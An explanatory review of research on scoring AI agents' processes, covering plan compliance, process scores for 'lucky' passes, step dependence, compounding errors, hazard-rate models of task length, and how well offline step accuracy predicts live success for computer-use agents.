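Liu, Dehghan and colleagues examined 21,120 runs to see whether SWE-agent followed its instructions. The standard plan has four phases: navigate to the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the program, and validate the patch with the agent's own tests. The compliance score has three parts:

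compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of the planned phases that appear in the run. Order is the largest share of the planned phases whose first appearances follow the planned order. Fidelity is 4 divided by the number of different phases in the plan and run combined, so it falls when the agent does something the plan doesn't mention.

| Run | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Compliance |
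|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the plan exactly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Follows the plan and also runs the existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Writes the reproduction test before navigating | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Date-parsing run, using a test written after the edit | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Date-parsing run, using only existing tests | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

The score penalises some sound approaches. Running the existing tests is sensible because a patch that breaks them fails the benchmark, yet it lowers compliance from 1 to 0.93. The date-parsing agent loses far more compliance if it uses a good test someone else has already written. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues acknowledge that extra actions aren't necessarily bad, but argue that they can distract the agent.

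Four models followed the standard plan in different ways. Devstral-small usually kept to the order but added other actions. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test and adapted its approach to the task's difficulty. DeepSeek-V3 rarely acted outside the plan but often skipped or reordered phases. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least.

Overall, agents followed the plan more closely in the runs that resolved the issue. Easy tasks alone could explain this, because an agent that finds the bug at once has little reason to depart from the plan. The researchers therefore also changed the plan and reran the agents, which gives better evidence of its effect. Removing the plan lowered the success rate. Repeating it every five steps reduced violations and raised the success rate.

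Adding steps to the plan could lower the agents' performance when the steps didn't fit the way the model normally worked, even though they followed good engineering practice. In one version, the researchers told the agents to run the existing tests before navigating and again after validation. In another, they asked for a summary of the changes before submission. Agents given a poor plan did worse than agents given no plan.

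Removing a phase from the instructions also hurt agents that usually ignored that phase, which complicates scoring by phase. If an agent seldom writes a reproduction test but does worse when the plan no longer mentions one, the mention must affect other parts of its work. Crediting the whole difference to the reproduction phase would therefore be a mistake, because the agent usually skipped that phase.

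On SWE-bench Pro, compliance with the standard plan fell by an average of 13%. Agents gave up early on reproducing the bug and checked their patches with existing tests. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues suggest that the plan guides agents less well on these harder tasks. Part of the fall may also come from the score, which counts using existing tests as a departure from the plan even if they were the best available.

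### Lucky passes

AgentLens tries to avoid depending on a single plan. Sahoo and colleagues built a separate reference for each task by merging several successful runs into a branching map of known solutions. When they scored a successful run, they left it out of its own reference. Four signals make up the score:

| Signal | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | 0.20 | Whether the run contains the same actions as the reference, in roughly the same order |
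| Coverage | 0.15 | How many of the reference's actions appear in the run, in any order |
| Coherence | 0.30 | Whether the agent moves forward from exploring to editing to verifying, without backtracking or retrying blindly |
| Timing | 0.35 | Whether the mix of phases in the early, middle and late parts of the run resembles the reference |

Coherence, for example, depends on moves between phases:

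coherence = forward moves / (forward moves + backward moves) × (1 − blind retries / all moves)

The date-parsing run moves forward from exploring to editing, from editing to testing, and from the second edit to the second test. If its return to editing after the failed test counts as a backward move, its coherence is 3/4, or 0.75. An agent that stopped after the flawed edit would have one forward move and no backward moves, for a perfect 1.0. It would score higher on coherence even though it never discovered its mistake, but the other signals would lower its score for the missing tests.

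How AgentLens classifies a step can also depend on which tool the agent uses. When an agent reopens a file it has edited, AgentLens counts the step as verification if the agent uses its file-reading tool. If the agent uses the command "cat" instead, it sees the same text, but AgentLens counts the step as exploration, and probably as a backward move.

Sahoo and colleagues scored 1,136 successful OpenHands runs on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They classed 229 as ideal, 785 as solid and 122 (10.7%) as lucky. The share of lucky runs ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. They sorted the lucky runs into five groups.

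| Type of lucky pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated, poorly organised attempts until one worked | 42 |
| Partial fix that passed because the tests had gaps | 41 |
| Short run with no verification | 19 |
| Valid but different approach | 15 |
| Excessive exploration | 5 |

The fourth group, about one in eight of the supposedly lucky runs, solved the task by a valid but unusual route that the reference didn't represent well. Without these runs, the lucky rate would be 9.4%. Some of the 19 short runs may also have been sound, since an agent that recognises an obvious one-line mistake can fix it correctly without a test. Other unusual runs scored better, because a run with little overlap could still get a good score for coherence and timing.

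"Lucky" is also a stronger word than the method supports. Sahoo and colleagues assigned the classes with a related score that weights the signals differently and adds 10 points for passing. They set the cut-off at 47 out of 100 because that value best separated passing runs from failing ones on the original score. A lucky pass is therefore a successful run with a low process score. Researchers could test for luck by repeating the same tasks and checking whether agents with low-scoring passes succeed less reliably.

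The four-signal score carries some information about success. A randomly chosen passing run scores higher than a randomly chosen failing run about 77% of the time. Simply comparing each run with the most similar successful run did slightly better, at about 81%. Both methods reward resemblance to earlier successes, so an agent with a new and better strategy might score lower until the reference includes its runs.

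Process scores also changed the models' ranking. GPT-4o came last of eight by pass rate, at 34.9%, but third by the average quality of its successful runs. Sahoo and colleagues warn that this average covers only the tasks each model solved, and they don't propose it as a replacement for pass rate. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3% of the time, but they classed 18.7% of its passes as lucky. A developer might want to read the lucky runs before trusting the agent with a weakly tested repository.

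### Choosing runs for training

A process score can help choose training examples even if it misjudges some runs. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* tested this with 155,144 successful coding runs. Its score combines seven measures that a program can compute from the log. The two with the most weight are whether the tools' output becomes more concentrated during the run (0.30) and whether the agent's stated intention matches its next action (0.25). The others cover the range of files in use, the variety of tools, the timing of the first edit, the response to errors, and obvious faults such as repeating the same failed command.

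These measures are rough. The first uses the variety of characters in the output as a sign that the agent is focusing on relevant evidence, but an agent stuck in a loop can produce the same pattern. The paper relies on its measures of tool variety and obvious faults to catch such loops.

The timing measure gives full marks when the first successful edit falls between 20% and 50% of the way through the run. Suppose an agent recognises the date bug immediately, makes its edit 10% of the way through, and spends the remaining steps testing. Its timing mark drops to 0.88, even though this approach is sound and quick. But timing has a weight of only 0.05, so the total score falls by about 0.006 if all seven measures apply, which is hardly enough to matter.

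The researchers excluded runs that were too long for their training set-up and built three sets of 1,024 from the remaining 38,382. One set came from the top of the ranking, one came from the bottom and one was drawn at random. All three had similar coverage of tasks and repositories. They then trained a separate copy of the same 30-billion-parameter model on each set. The copy trained on the top-ranked runs did better on SWE-bench Verified than the other two.

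Structural selection helped, but the experiment doesn't show which part of the score was responsible. Obvious faults appeared in 1.0% of the top set, 13.6% of the random set and 64.3% of the bottom set. The top-ranked runs were also shorter, averaging 34 steps compared with 41 in the random set and 53 in the bottom set. Removing loops and repeated errors might have produced much of the benefit without the subtler measures. Comparing the top set with random runs free of obvious faults would help settle this.

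Selecting runs for training can tolerate mistakes that would be unfair in a ranking of agents. With more than 38,000 runs to choose from, discarding a sound but unusual one does little harm. The danger is discarding nearly all the unusual runs. The researchers rejected one candidate measure that had passed their numerical checks because, when they included it, 99.9% of the top-ranked set showed a single pattern of behaviour. A model trained on that set would have had almost no examples of other ways to fix a bug.

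## How steps depend on one another

Steps can depend on one another in at least five ways, and each causes a different error when an evaluator scores steps separately. For example, knowing where a bug was helped a coding agent far more when it already had a test that reproduced the bug.

| Dependence | Example | Error in isolated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that only work together | The agent renames a function and must also update every call to it | The rename gets credit even if the agent never updates the calls |
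| Steps that can replace each other | Two searches return the same useful page | The same information gets credit twice |
| Information that pays off later | The agent reads a settings file that matters twenty steps later | The step looks irrelevant |
| Recovery from an earlier mistake | A failed test leads the agent to correct its edit | The flawed edit still counts against the run after its harm is gone |
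| Errors that stay in the context | The agent notes down the wrong customer number and keeps using it | One mistake looks like many |

A single run can contain several of these dependencies. In the date-parsing run, the failed test and the revised edit repaired an earlier mistake, and neither would have worked without the other.

### Steps that need or replace each other

Suppose an agent renames a function in one step and updates all the calls to it in another. To measure what each step contributed, an evaluator undoes one step at a time, keeping the other. Undoing either one breaks the program, so each appears responsible for the whole success, and the two scores add up to twice the gain. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes the same double counting in failures that require two bad steps.

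When steps can replace each other, scoring them by removing one at a time gives them too little credit. If two searches return the same page, the agent needs only one of them, so both score zero. *AUDITA* (2026) gives an example in which two planning agents each produce the same unsafe plan for a robot. Correcting one planner doesn't prevent the incident, so changing one planner at a time makes neither appear responsible.

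Steps that are each acceptable can also cause harm in combination. In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) planted a similar pattern in a simulated payment system, using faulty messages instead of agent steps. In 126 episodes, two faults lost money only when they occurred together. In another 70, either fault was enough to cause the loss. Repairing one message at a time identified a cause in all 126 episodes where both faults were needed, but in none of the 70 where either was enough.

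In 27.8% of simulated episodes, losses did not divide into separate contributions. This share depends on how the simulator generates faults, and fixed programs made the decisions, so it doesn't show how often the problem arises with language models.

### Information that pays off later

*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) tests how well a document's usefulness on its own predicts its usefulness to an agent. One question asks for the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii, who passed bills on global warming. The agent's first search finds a passage naming the governor as Linda Lingle. The passage doesn't mention her party, so it is useless on its own. But the agent needs her name for its next search, which finds the answer.

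The researchers used 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that typically need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The agent ran on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and could search up to four times, reading up to ten passages after each search. For each passage it read, the researchers deleted that passage, kept everything before it the same, and let the agent continue from there. They measured the passage's causal usefulness by adding three changes, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

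causal usefulness = loss in answer quality + loss in the quality of the next search + extra turns needed

Static usefulness was measured by having a separate reader answer the question with and without one passage, and checking whether the passage improved the answer. This produced 23,322 comparisons.

| | Deleting the passage made the run worse | Deleting it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Passage helped the separate reader | 1.1% | 2.2% |
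| Passage did not help the separate reader | 35.7% | 61.0% |

The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.026, practically zero. Some passages helped the reader but not the agent because the agent already had the information. In the Hawaii example, the agent had read earlier that Lingle was the first Republican governor since 1962, so a later passage about her party changed nothing.

However, the 35.7% is not strong evidence that agents need a third of what they read. Only 3.3% of the passages helped the separate reader at all, so nearly every passage that mattered to the agent had to fall in the bottom row. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that two unrelated measures would have put 35.6% there. They repeated the comparison with search-engine rankings as the static measure, keeping only the 9,600 cases where two ranking methods agreed. The corresponding share was 27.2%, and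 the correlation was again close to zero.

The causal measure is probably noisy too. A passage counted as useful if deleting it made the agent take even one extra turn. On average, deletion made the final answer very slightly better, so helpful deletions must have offset the harmful ones. Some of these effects may be chance, since any small change to what a model reads can change what it does next. Deletion hurt the run for 34% of the passages that helped the reader and 37% of those that didn't, which also suggests noise. Swapping one irrelevant passage for another would show how much of the effect is chance.

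The study has some direct evidence of how early passages help. Names that distinguished relevant passages from irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant passages. But with a slightly stricter cut-off for causal usefulness, names in the bottom-left cell's passages appeared in the next query only 3.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% for passages that both measures classed as useless.

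Delayed effects are also hard for models to predict. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on choices that arise during long tasks, and most of their errors were on choices where the deciding evidence appears only in later work. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest changed one model's accuracy by only −0.2 points and another's by 2.2. An LLM judge that scores such a choice without seeing what followed would probably have the same difficulty.

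### Recovery from an earlier mistake

The value of a correction depends on the mistake it corrects. If the date-parsing agent's edit at step 5 had been correct, revising it at step 7 would have gained nothing. Whether an agent recovers also depends on what it can find out about the mistake.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused agents two-thirds of the way through filling in a plan, such as a week of meals. Each agent had saved a wrong value and not corrected it. The researchers edited the record of the run in several ways and had another model continue, 638 times for each version. The table shows how often the next few unfinished or incorrect slots ended up correct.

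| What the new model saw | Slots correct |
|---|---|
| The original record | 50% |
| The original record and a note with no useful content | 51% |
| The original record and a note explaining the error and giving the correct value | 66% |
| A record altered to show that the agent had saved the correct value | 44% |

Both of the last two versions contained the correct value, but the altered record implied that nothing was left to fix. The note also came as a message from the user, while the altered value appeared in the agent's own action, so the experiment can't show that truthfulness alone made the difference.

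Misleading records also arise without anyone editing them. In 393 of the 1,074 original runs where the agent declared the task finished, it had left a wrong value in the plan after a message confirmed that the value was saved. The agent had received no indication that the value was wrong.

In a second experiment, the researchers paused agents that were using everyday apps just after a change to a database. They independently varied whether the change had taken effect and whether the agent saw a message reporting success or failure. These are the success rates on the whole task for two models combined.

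| Message the agent saw | Change had not taken effect | Change had taken effect |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

The separability test gives an interaction of 27 points, calculated from the unrounded rates, so the value of a success message depends heavily on whether it is true. The value of the agent's next action does too, because moving on to the next part of the task is sensible only if the message is true. The step looks identical in the log either way.

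Agents recover less reliably when nothing outside the model points to the error. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, cites a comparison of three models that tried to correct themselves without outside feedback. GPT-3.5 initially answered 66% of questions correctly and fixed 26.8% of its errors. The strongest model initially answered 94% correctly but fixed only 16.7% of its errors, perhaps because they were harder to notice. An agent that gets most steps right may therefore not recover from the ones it gets wrong.

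### Errors that stay in the context

A model's own mistakes can make its later steps worse. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) showed this with a task that requires no planning. The prompt pairs common words with numbers, and at each turn the model sees one word and adds its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

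The researchers also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This score fell as the runs went on, so the model was making new mistakes more often, not just carrying old ones forward.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, small models still did worse than on the first turn, which suggests that length alone hurts them. With more errors, accuracy fell further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) were nearly perfect after a clean history but also got worse as errors increased. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest it happens because language models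 learn to continue text in the way it has been going.

Thinking models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, largely did not show the effect. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable for the thinking versions of Qwen3 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or they may not have used their earlier answers, which their written reasoning did not mention. If the second explanation is right, they would be less protected in a task where the agent has to build on its earlier work.

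Asking models to check their previous answers gave mixed results. Showing them only the most recent turns helped, but this task needs nothing older than the last total. A coding agent shown only its last few steps could lose access to the bug report.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for similar behaviour in annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that it appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (which tests general assistants), 33% on WebShop (an online shopping task) and 48% on ALFWorld (text-based household tasks). These figures are rough because an agent that repeats a mistake may just be stuck on a hard problem.

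A follow-up from October 2026, Serval's *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, shows that "accuracy per step" can combine accuracy on several different tasks. Serval gave Qwen3-8B, a small model run without thinking, a list of 400 records to process one at a time. For each record, the model had to write the record's position in the list, copy a code, add two numbers and flag any code it had already seen. Serval scored these four tasks separately in 20 runs on each of two machines.

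The model became less reliable at recognising repeated codes as the runs went on. On one machine, the chance of a first error of this kind rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Part of the increase came from the design, since codes could reappear after 150 or 300 records only late in the run. But the model also flagged new codes as repeats once in the first half of the runs and 39 times in the second. Copying and adding stayed roughly stable, and the model never lost count in 8,000 steps.

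The count was still easy to disrupt. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs on both machines, while its copying and adding changed little. In another test, Serval added 10 to a single count in the model's history around step 100. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count came before every later record, all 20 runs returned to the right number, usually at the next step.

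The corrupted count shows how scoring steps in isolation can mislead. If the scorer checks that each number is one more than the last, the run contains one error, which hides the lasting damage. If it compares each number with the true count, the run has about 100 errors by step 200, which makes the model look as though it can't count.

Serval's first scoring method had a related fault. It gave each step only one error label, so a counting error could hide an addition error in the same step.

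These results come from one small model and a very simple count. In the earlier experiments, the running total went wrong even without irrelevant text, perhaps because the model had to look up a number and add it on each turn.

### The independence argument

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and every step has to be right, then a task of n steps succeeds with probability

P(success) = pⁿ.

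If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, an agent completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99 and n = 100, this is about 0.37. The longest task the agent completes with probability at least s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

| Success per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
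| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 steps |

People often use this formula to argue that agents can't handle long tasks. Sinha and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from it, because raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times longer. They also state that the formula assumes that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that the agent never corrects an error.

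An agent that fixes its own mistakes is more likely to succeed. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but promptly fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage. Its chance of success over 100 steps is then about 90%, compared with 37% if it fixed none.

Dependence between errors can also raise the success rate. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half of its tasks and 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average is 99% per step, and it completes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 57%, of 100-step tasks. If errors were independent, it would complete only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Multiplying step scores to score a whole run also leaves out this dependence.

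Self-conditioning doesn't affect pⁿ if a single mistake is fatal, because the run has already failed at the first mistake. It lowers the success rate only when the agent could otherwise have recovered.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, compared this formula with the results of 23,392 attempts by ten open-weight models at tasks of different lengths. Some models declined faster than predicted. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, on tasks about four times as long. The actual rate was 22.2%. The researchers see this as a sign that errors are positively correlated, because an agent that becomes confused tends to stay confused.

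But positive correlation alone would make long tasks succeed more often than the formula predicts, as in the example with two kinds of task. A faster decline suggests that the longer tasks were harder per step, or that agents became worse at recovering. The strongest models did not show this faster decline. By the same calculation, DeepSeek V3's success rate should have fallen from 92.9% to 74.5% on the long tasks, but it was 84.8%.

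The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Khanal and colleagues note that some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes take an agent only four to eight actions.

In some areas, late-2026 models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for working 3D scenes in which one event causes the next. GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was roughly a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell much less when it worked through Codex CLI, a program for running coding agents, so the decline doesn't depend on the model alone.

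### Constant and declining hazards

The same argument works with time instead of steps. A hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment, given that the agent has not failed yet. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard. Success would then fall like the amount of a radioactive substance:

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T),

where t is the length of the task and T is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the success rate. The time is how long a person would need for the task, not how long the agent takes.

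Ord tested this on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The formula predicts that an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about 0.32 times as long as its half-life. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25 (15 minutes against a half-life of 59 minutes), within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

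In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that this hypothesis was probably wrong. A new analysis of the data had used a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

S(t) = (1/2)^((t/T)ᵏ).

The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k for AI agents were around 0.6, all significantly below 1, and the estimate for people was about 0.37. The table shows what these values imply for a half-life of one hour.

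| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A declining hazard makes long tasks look more achievable but very high reliability harder to reach. With a constant hazard, this agent would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to about 52 seconds. With the declining hazard of a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, that limit falls to about three seconds. Ord warns that such figures are highly uncertain, because another curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% limit about 20 times as long.

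METR's curve compares different tasks of different lengths and doesn't follow agents through one task, so it doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Ord noted in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could make the hazard appear to decline.

Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a 10% chance of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. Neither rate ever changes. Overall success is

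S(t) = 0.5 × 0.9ᵗ + 0.5 × 0.5ᵗ.

| Task length | Overall success | Apparent chance of failure in the last hour | Share of successes that are easy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 70.0% | 30.0% | 64% |
| 2 hours | 53.0% | 24.3% | 76% |
| 3 hours | 42.7% | 19.4% | 85% |
| 4 hours | 35.9% | 15.9% | 91% |
| 5 hours | 31.1% | 13.5% | 95% |
| 6 hours | 27.4% | 12.0% | 97% |

The apparent hazard falls from 30% to 12% only because nearly all the long tasks that succeed are easy ones. An evaluator who treated 70% as the success rate for every hour of work would predict that 0.7⁴, or 24%, of four-hour tasks succeed, but the true figure is 36%.

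### What repeated runs can show

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem is general. A success curve of the kind METR fits can't rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however precisely researchers measure the curve. Zhao also simulated tasks with constant hazards and varying difficulty, and fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The estimated k was 0.53, close to the values that led Ord to believe hazards decline.

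Running the same task several times provides the missing information. If an agent has a constant hazard on a task, its chance of succeeding twice in a row equals its chance of succeeding once on a task of the same kind that is twice as long. In the mixture above, the chance of succeeding twice in a row on a one-hour task is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 53%, the same as the chance of succeeding once on a two-hour task.

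Now suppose the overall curve is the same, but every task of a given length is equally hard and the hazard really does decline. Two attempts at a one-hour task would both succeed with probability 0.7², or 49%. A single attempt at a task of about 2.3 hours has the same success rate, so the ratio of the two lengths is about 2.3. A ratio above 2 points to a declining hazard, a ratio of 2 to a constant one, and a ratio below 2 to one that rises at least part of the time.

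Zhao applied this test to METR's data from repeated runs. None of the models showed clear evidence of a declining hazard. In the older of two data releases, the five strongest models all had ratios clearly below 2, which suggests a hazard that rises during the task. Results from the newer release were less consistent. The median ratio across 20 models was about 1.6, but none of the ten strongest models was clearly below 2 when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed while being timed.

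A ratio below 2 doesn't prove that agents get worse as they go, because the ratio would also fall below 2 if longer tasks were harder per minute for an agent. The data can't separate these explanations because they don't include the same task at different lengths. The test also assumes that repeated runs are independent, that long tasks contain the same mixture of difficulty as short ones, and that a two-hour task is equivalent to a one-hour task that continues for another hour.

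Experiments that score each step can measure the hazard more directly. Serval looked only at steps with no earlier error of any kind, which removes self-conditioning. On one machine, mistakes in recognising repeated codes still rose from 3 in 2,682 steps in the first half of the runs to 5 in 385 in the second. Eight errors are too few to settle the question, and the late records included harder repeats. Zhao recommends running the same task repeatedly at several lengths and deliberately inserting errors, which would help distinguish between hard tasks, poor recovery and mistakes that cause further mistakes.

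## Whether step accuracy predicts success in computer-use agents

Computer-use agents operate a phone or computer by looking at screenshots and choosing actions, such as tapping a button or typing text. Researchers can test the step-wise assumption directly by scoring the same agent with and without the dependence between its steps.

In an offline test, the agent works from a recording of somebody completing a task. At each step, it sees the recorded screen and the actions that led there, and proposes the next action. The evaluator checks whether the proposal matches the recorded action, and moves on to the next recorded screen either way. In a live test, the agent's actions take effect, and the evaluator checks whether it completed the task.

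Suppose a recording shows somebody adding a dentist's appointment to a calendar in ten steps. An agent proposes the recorded action at every step except step 3, where it tries to open the clock app. Its offline score is 90%, because the test starts step 4 from the recorded calendar screen regardless of what the agent proposed at step 3. In a live test, the agent would start step 4 in the clock app, and the result would depend on whether it went back to the calendar.

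The offline score applies the step-wise assumption literally. It is the mean of separate step scores, and the agent's action at one step can't affect another because the history it sees comes from someone else's run. The agent therefore can't recover from an error, and an error can't carry over into later steps.

Developers use offline tests because live ones are slow and expensive. *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that live tests are hard to repeat exactly and give only one result per task. But the recordings used in offline tests have faults too. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the error rate in AndroidControl, a set of phone recordings, at roughly 20%, counting wrong action types and wrong screen positions. A perfect agent would lose marks at those steps, so Yang, Wu and colleagues corrected the recordings they used for testing.

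### A bound on live success

Yang, Wu and colleagues also proved a lower limit on how often an agent succeeds live, given its offline score:

J ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| J | The agent's chance of completing a live task |
| H | The maximum number of steps |
| M | Offline step match, the average chance that the agent chooses the recorded action |
| η | The average chance that it chooses a different action that is also valid |
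| C | The largest ratio, over all states and steps, between how often the live agent is in a state at that step and how often the state appears in the recordings |

An action is invalid if it neither matches the recording nor works as an alternative, so 1 − M − η is the agent's average chance of an invalid action in the recorded states. Multiplying by C accounts for the fact that a live agent may spend more time in states it handles badly. Multiplying by H then gives an upper limit on the chance of at least one invalid action during the run. The proof assumes that every failed run contains an invalid action, so the agent's success rate is at least 1 − CH(1 − M − η).

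That assumption requires a strict definition of validity. An agent that makes slow but sensible progress can run out of steps and fail without taking an invalid action, unless slow actions are considered invalid.

Step match can mislead because it counts valid actions as errors when they differ from the recording. For example, an agent could open the calendar by tapping its icon or by searching for its name, but the recording shows only one of these. Suppose two agents each match the recorded action on 60% of steps. The first chooses a valid alternative on another 35% of steps, and the second on only 5%. The first agent therefore takes invalid actions on 5% of steps and the second on 35%, but they get the same offline score.

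The offline score can also mislead because of C, since a live agent reaches states that are rare in the recordings or missing from them. No recording of the calendar task shows how to get back from the clock app, so the score doesn't measure whether an agent can do so. The bound doesn't apply if the agent can reach a state outside the recordings, and real agents often reach such states.

Even where it applies, the bound is very loose. Suppose every recording has ten steps and no state appears twice. A live agent is always in an opening state at step 1, but only a tenth of recorded states are opening states, so C is at least 10 even for an agent that copies the recordings exactly. With H also 10, the bound is above zero only if the chance of an invalid action is below 1%. The best agent that Yang, Wu and colleagues trained, GUI-Libra-8B, matched 64.3% of actions in multi-step phone tasks.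 Nearly all its mismatches would have to be valid alternatives for the bound to guarantee anything. The formula helps explain why offline scores mislead, but it can't convert an offline score into a live success rate.

The researchers also looked for these effects while training agents by reinforcement learning on recorded steps. Some training runs included a penalty for drifting from the starting model's behaviour, which should limit changes in both C and η. Across saved versions of the agents, the correlation between offline and live scores was 0.89 in runs with the penalty and 0.63 in runs without it. Without the penalty, the training reward kept rising while both scores fell.

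This fits the theory, but the reported p-values imply only about 14 saved versions in each group. That is too few to be confident that the two correlations really differ, especially since many are successive stages of the same training run.

### Six models on AndroidWorld

In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared step match with success on AndroidWorld, a live test of phone tasks. They also tried a semi-online test, which still shows the agent recorded screens but changes the history it sees. When the agent's action matches the recorded one, its action and reasoning stay in the history, so it can build on them in later steps. When the action doesn't match, the recorded action replaces it, so the agent never has to deal with the effects of its own mistakes.

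| Model | Offline step match | Semi-online step match | Live success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct | 56.7% | 55.9% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 60.4% | 62.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 74.1% | 76.2% | 65.9% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 65.5% | 67.4% | 66.4% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 71.0% | 71.7% | 67.0% |

Choosing an agent by step accuracy can mean picking the one that completes far fewer tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-3B matched slightly more recorded actions than Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking (56.7% against 54.5%), but it completed only 13% of the live tasks, against 52%. Among the stronger models, UI-Venus-Navi-72B and GUI-Owl-7B differ by almost nine points in step accuracy but by only half a point in live task success.

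Offline step match had an R² of 0.48 with live success, meaning that a straight line fitted to the six points accounts for 48% of its variation. The semi-online test had an R² of 0.62. Qu and colleagues present the semi-online score as a closer approximation to live performance, but not as a substitute for measuring it.

Six models are too few to establish much. Neither relationship is statistically significant at the 5% level, and the 95% confidence interval for the offline correlation runs from about −0.3 to almost 1. The semi-online test's advantage also depends on which models and scores are used. Removing Qwen2.5-VL-3B reverses the order, with an R² of 0.67 for the offline test and 0.65 for the semi-online test. The paper also gives two semi-online scores for Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, and using the lower one (54.8%) reduces the semi-online R² to 0.54.

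Live scores can also vary for the same model. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct completed 47.6% of AndroidWorld tasks according to the table, but only 30.4% when Yang, Wu and colleagues tested it with a limit of 20 steps, and 39.1% when they added a component that summarised each step. Some of the disagreement between offline and live results may therefore come from the software around the model and the rules of the live test.

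A larger comparison is more favourable to step scores. Yang, Wu and colleagues report AndroidWorld success rates for 13 models, along with their step match on the corrected phone recordings, and the two measures have a correlation of about 0.87. They ran the models under one protocol, and both tests use Android phones, which probably strengthens the correlation. However, they made four of the models by training four of the others, so the 13 results are not all independent. There are also large exceptions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B are less than three points apart in step match (46.5% and 49.3%), but their AndroidWorld success rates are 7.8% and 27.0%.

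Written reasoning may explain some of these exceptions. Yang, Wu and colleagues trained and tested one small agent with and without reasoning before each action.

| Test | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Step match on web recordings | 42.7% | 43.4% |
| Step match on phone recordings | 55.8% | 48.7% |
| Live success on AndroidWorld | 25.2% | 12.2% |

Removing reasoning halved the success rate in live runs, while step match fell by about an eighth on the phone recordings and rose slightly on the web recordings. This is likely because reasoning helps most on unfamiliar screens, which an agent sees more often in live runs, where its own actions determine the next screen.

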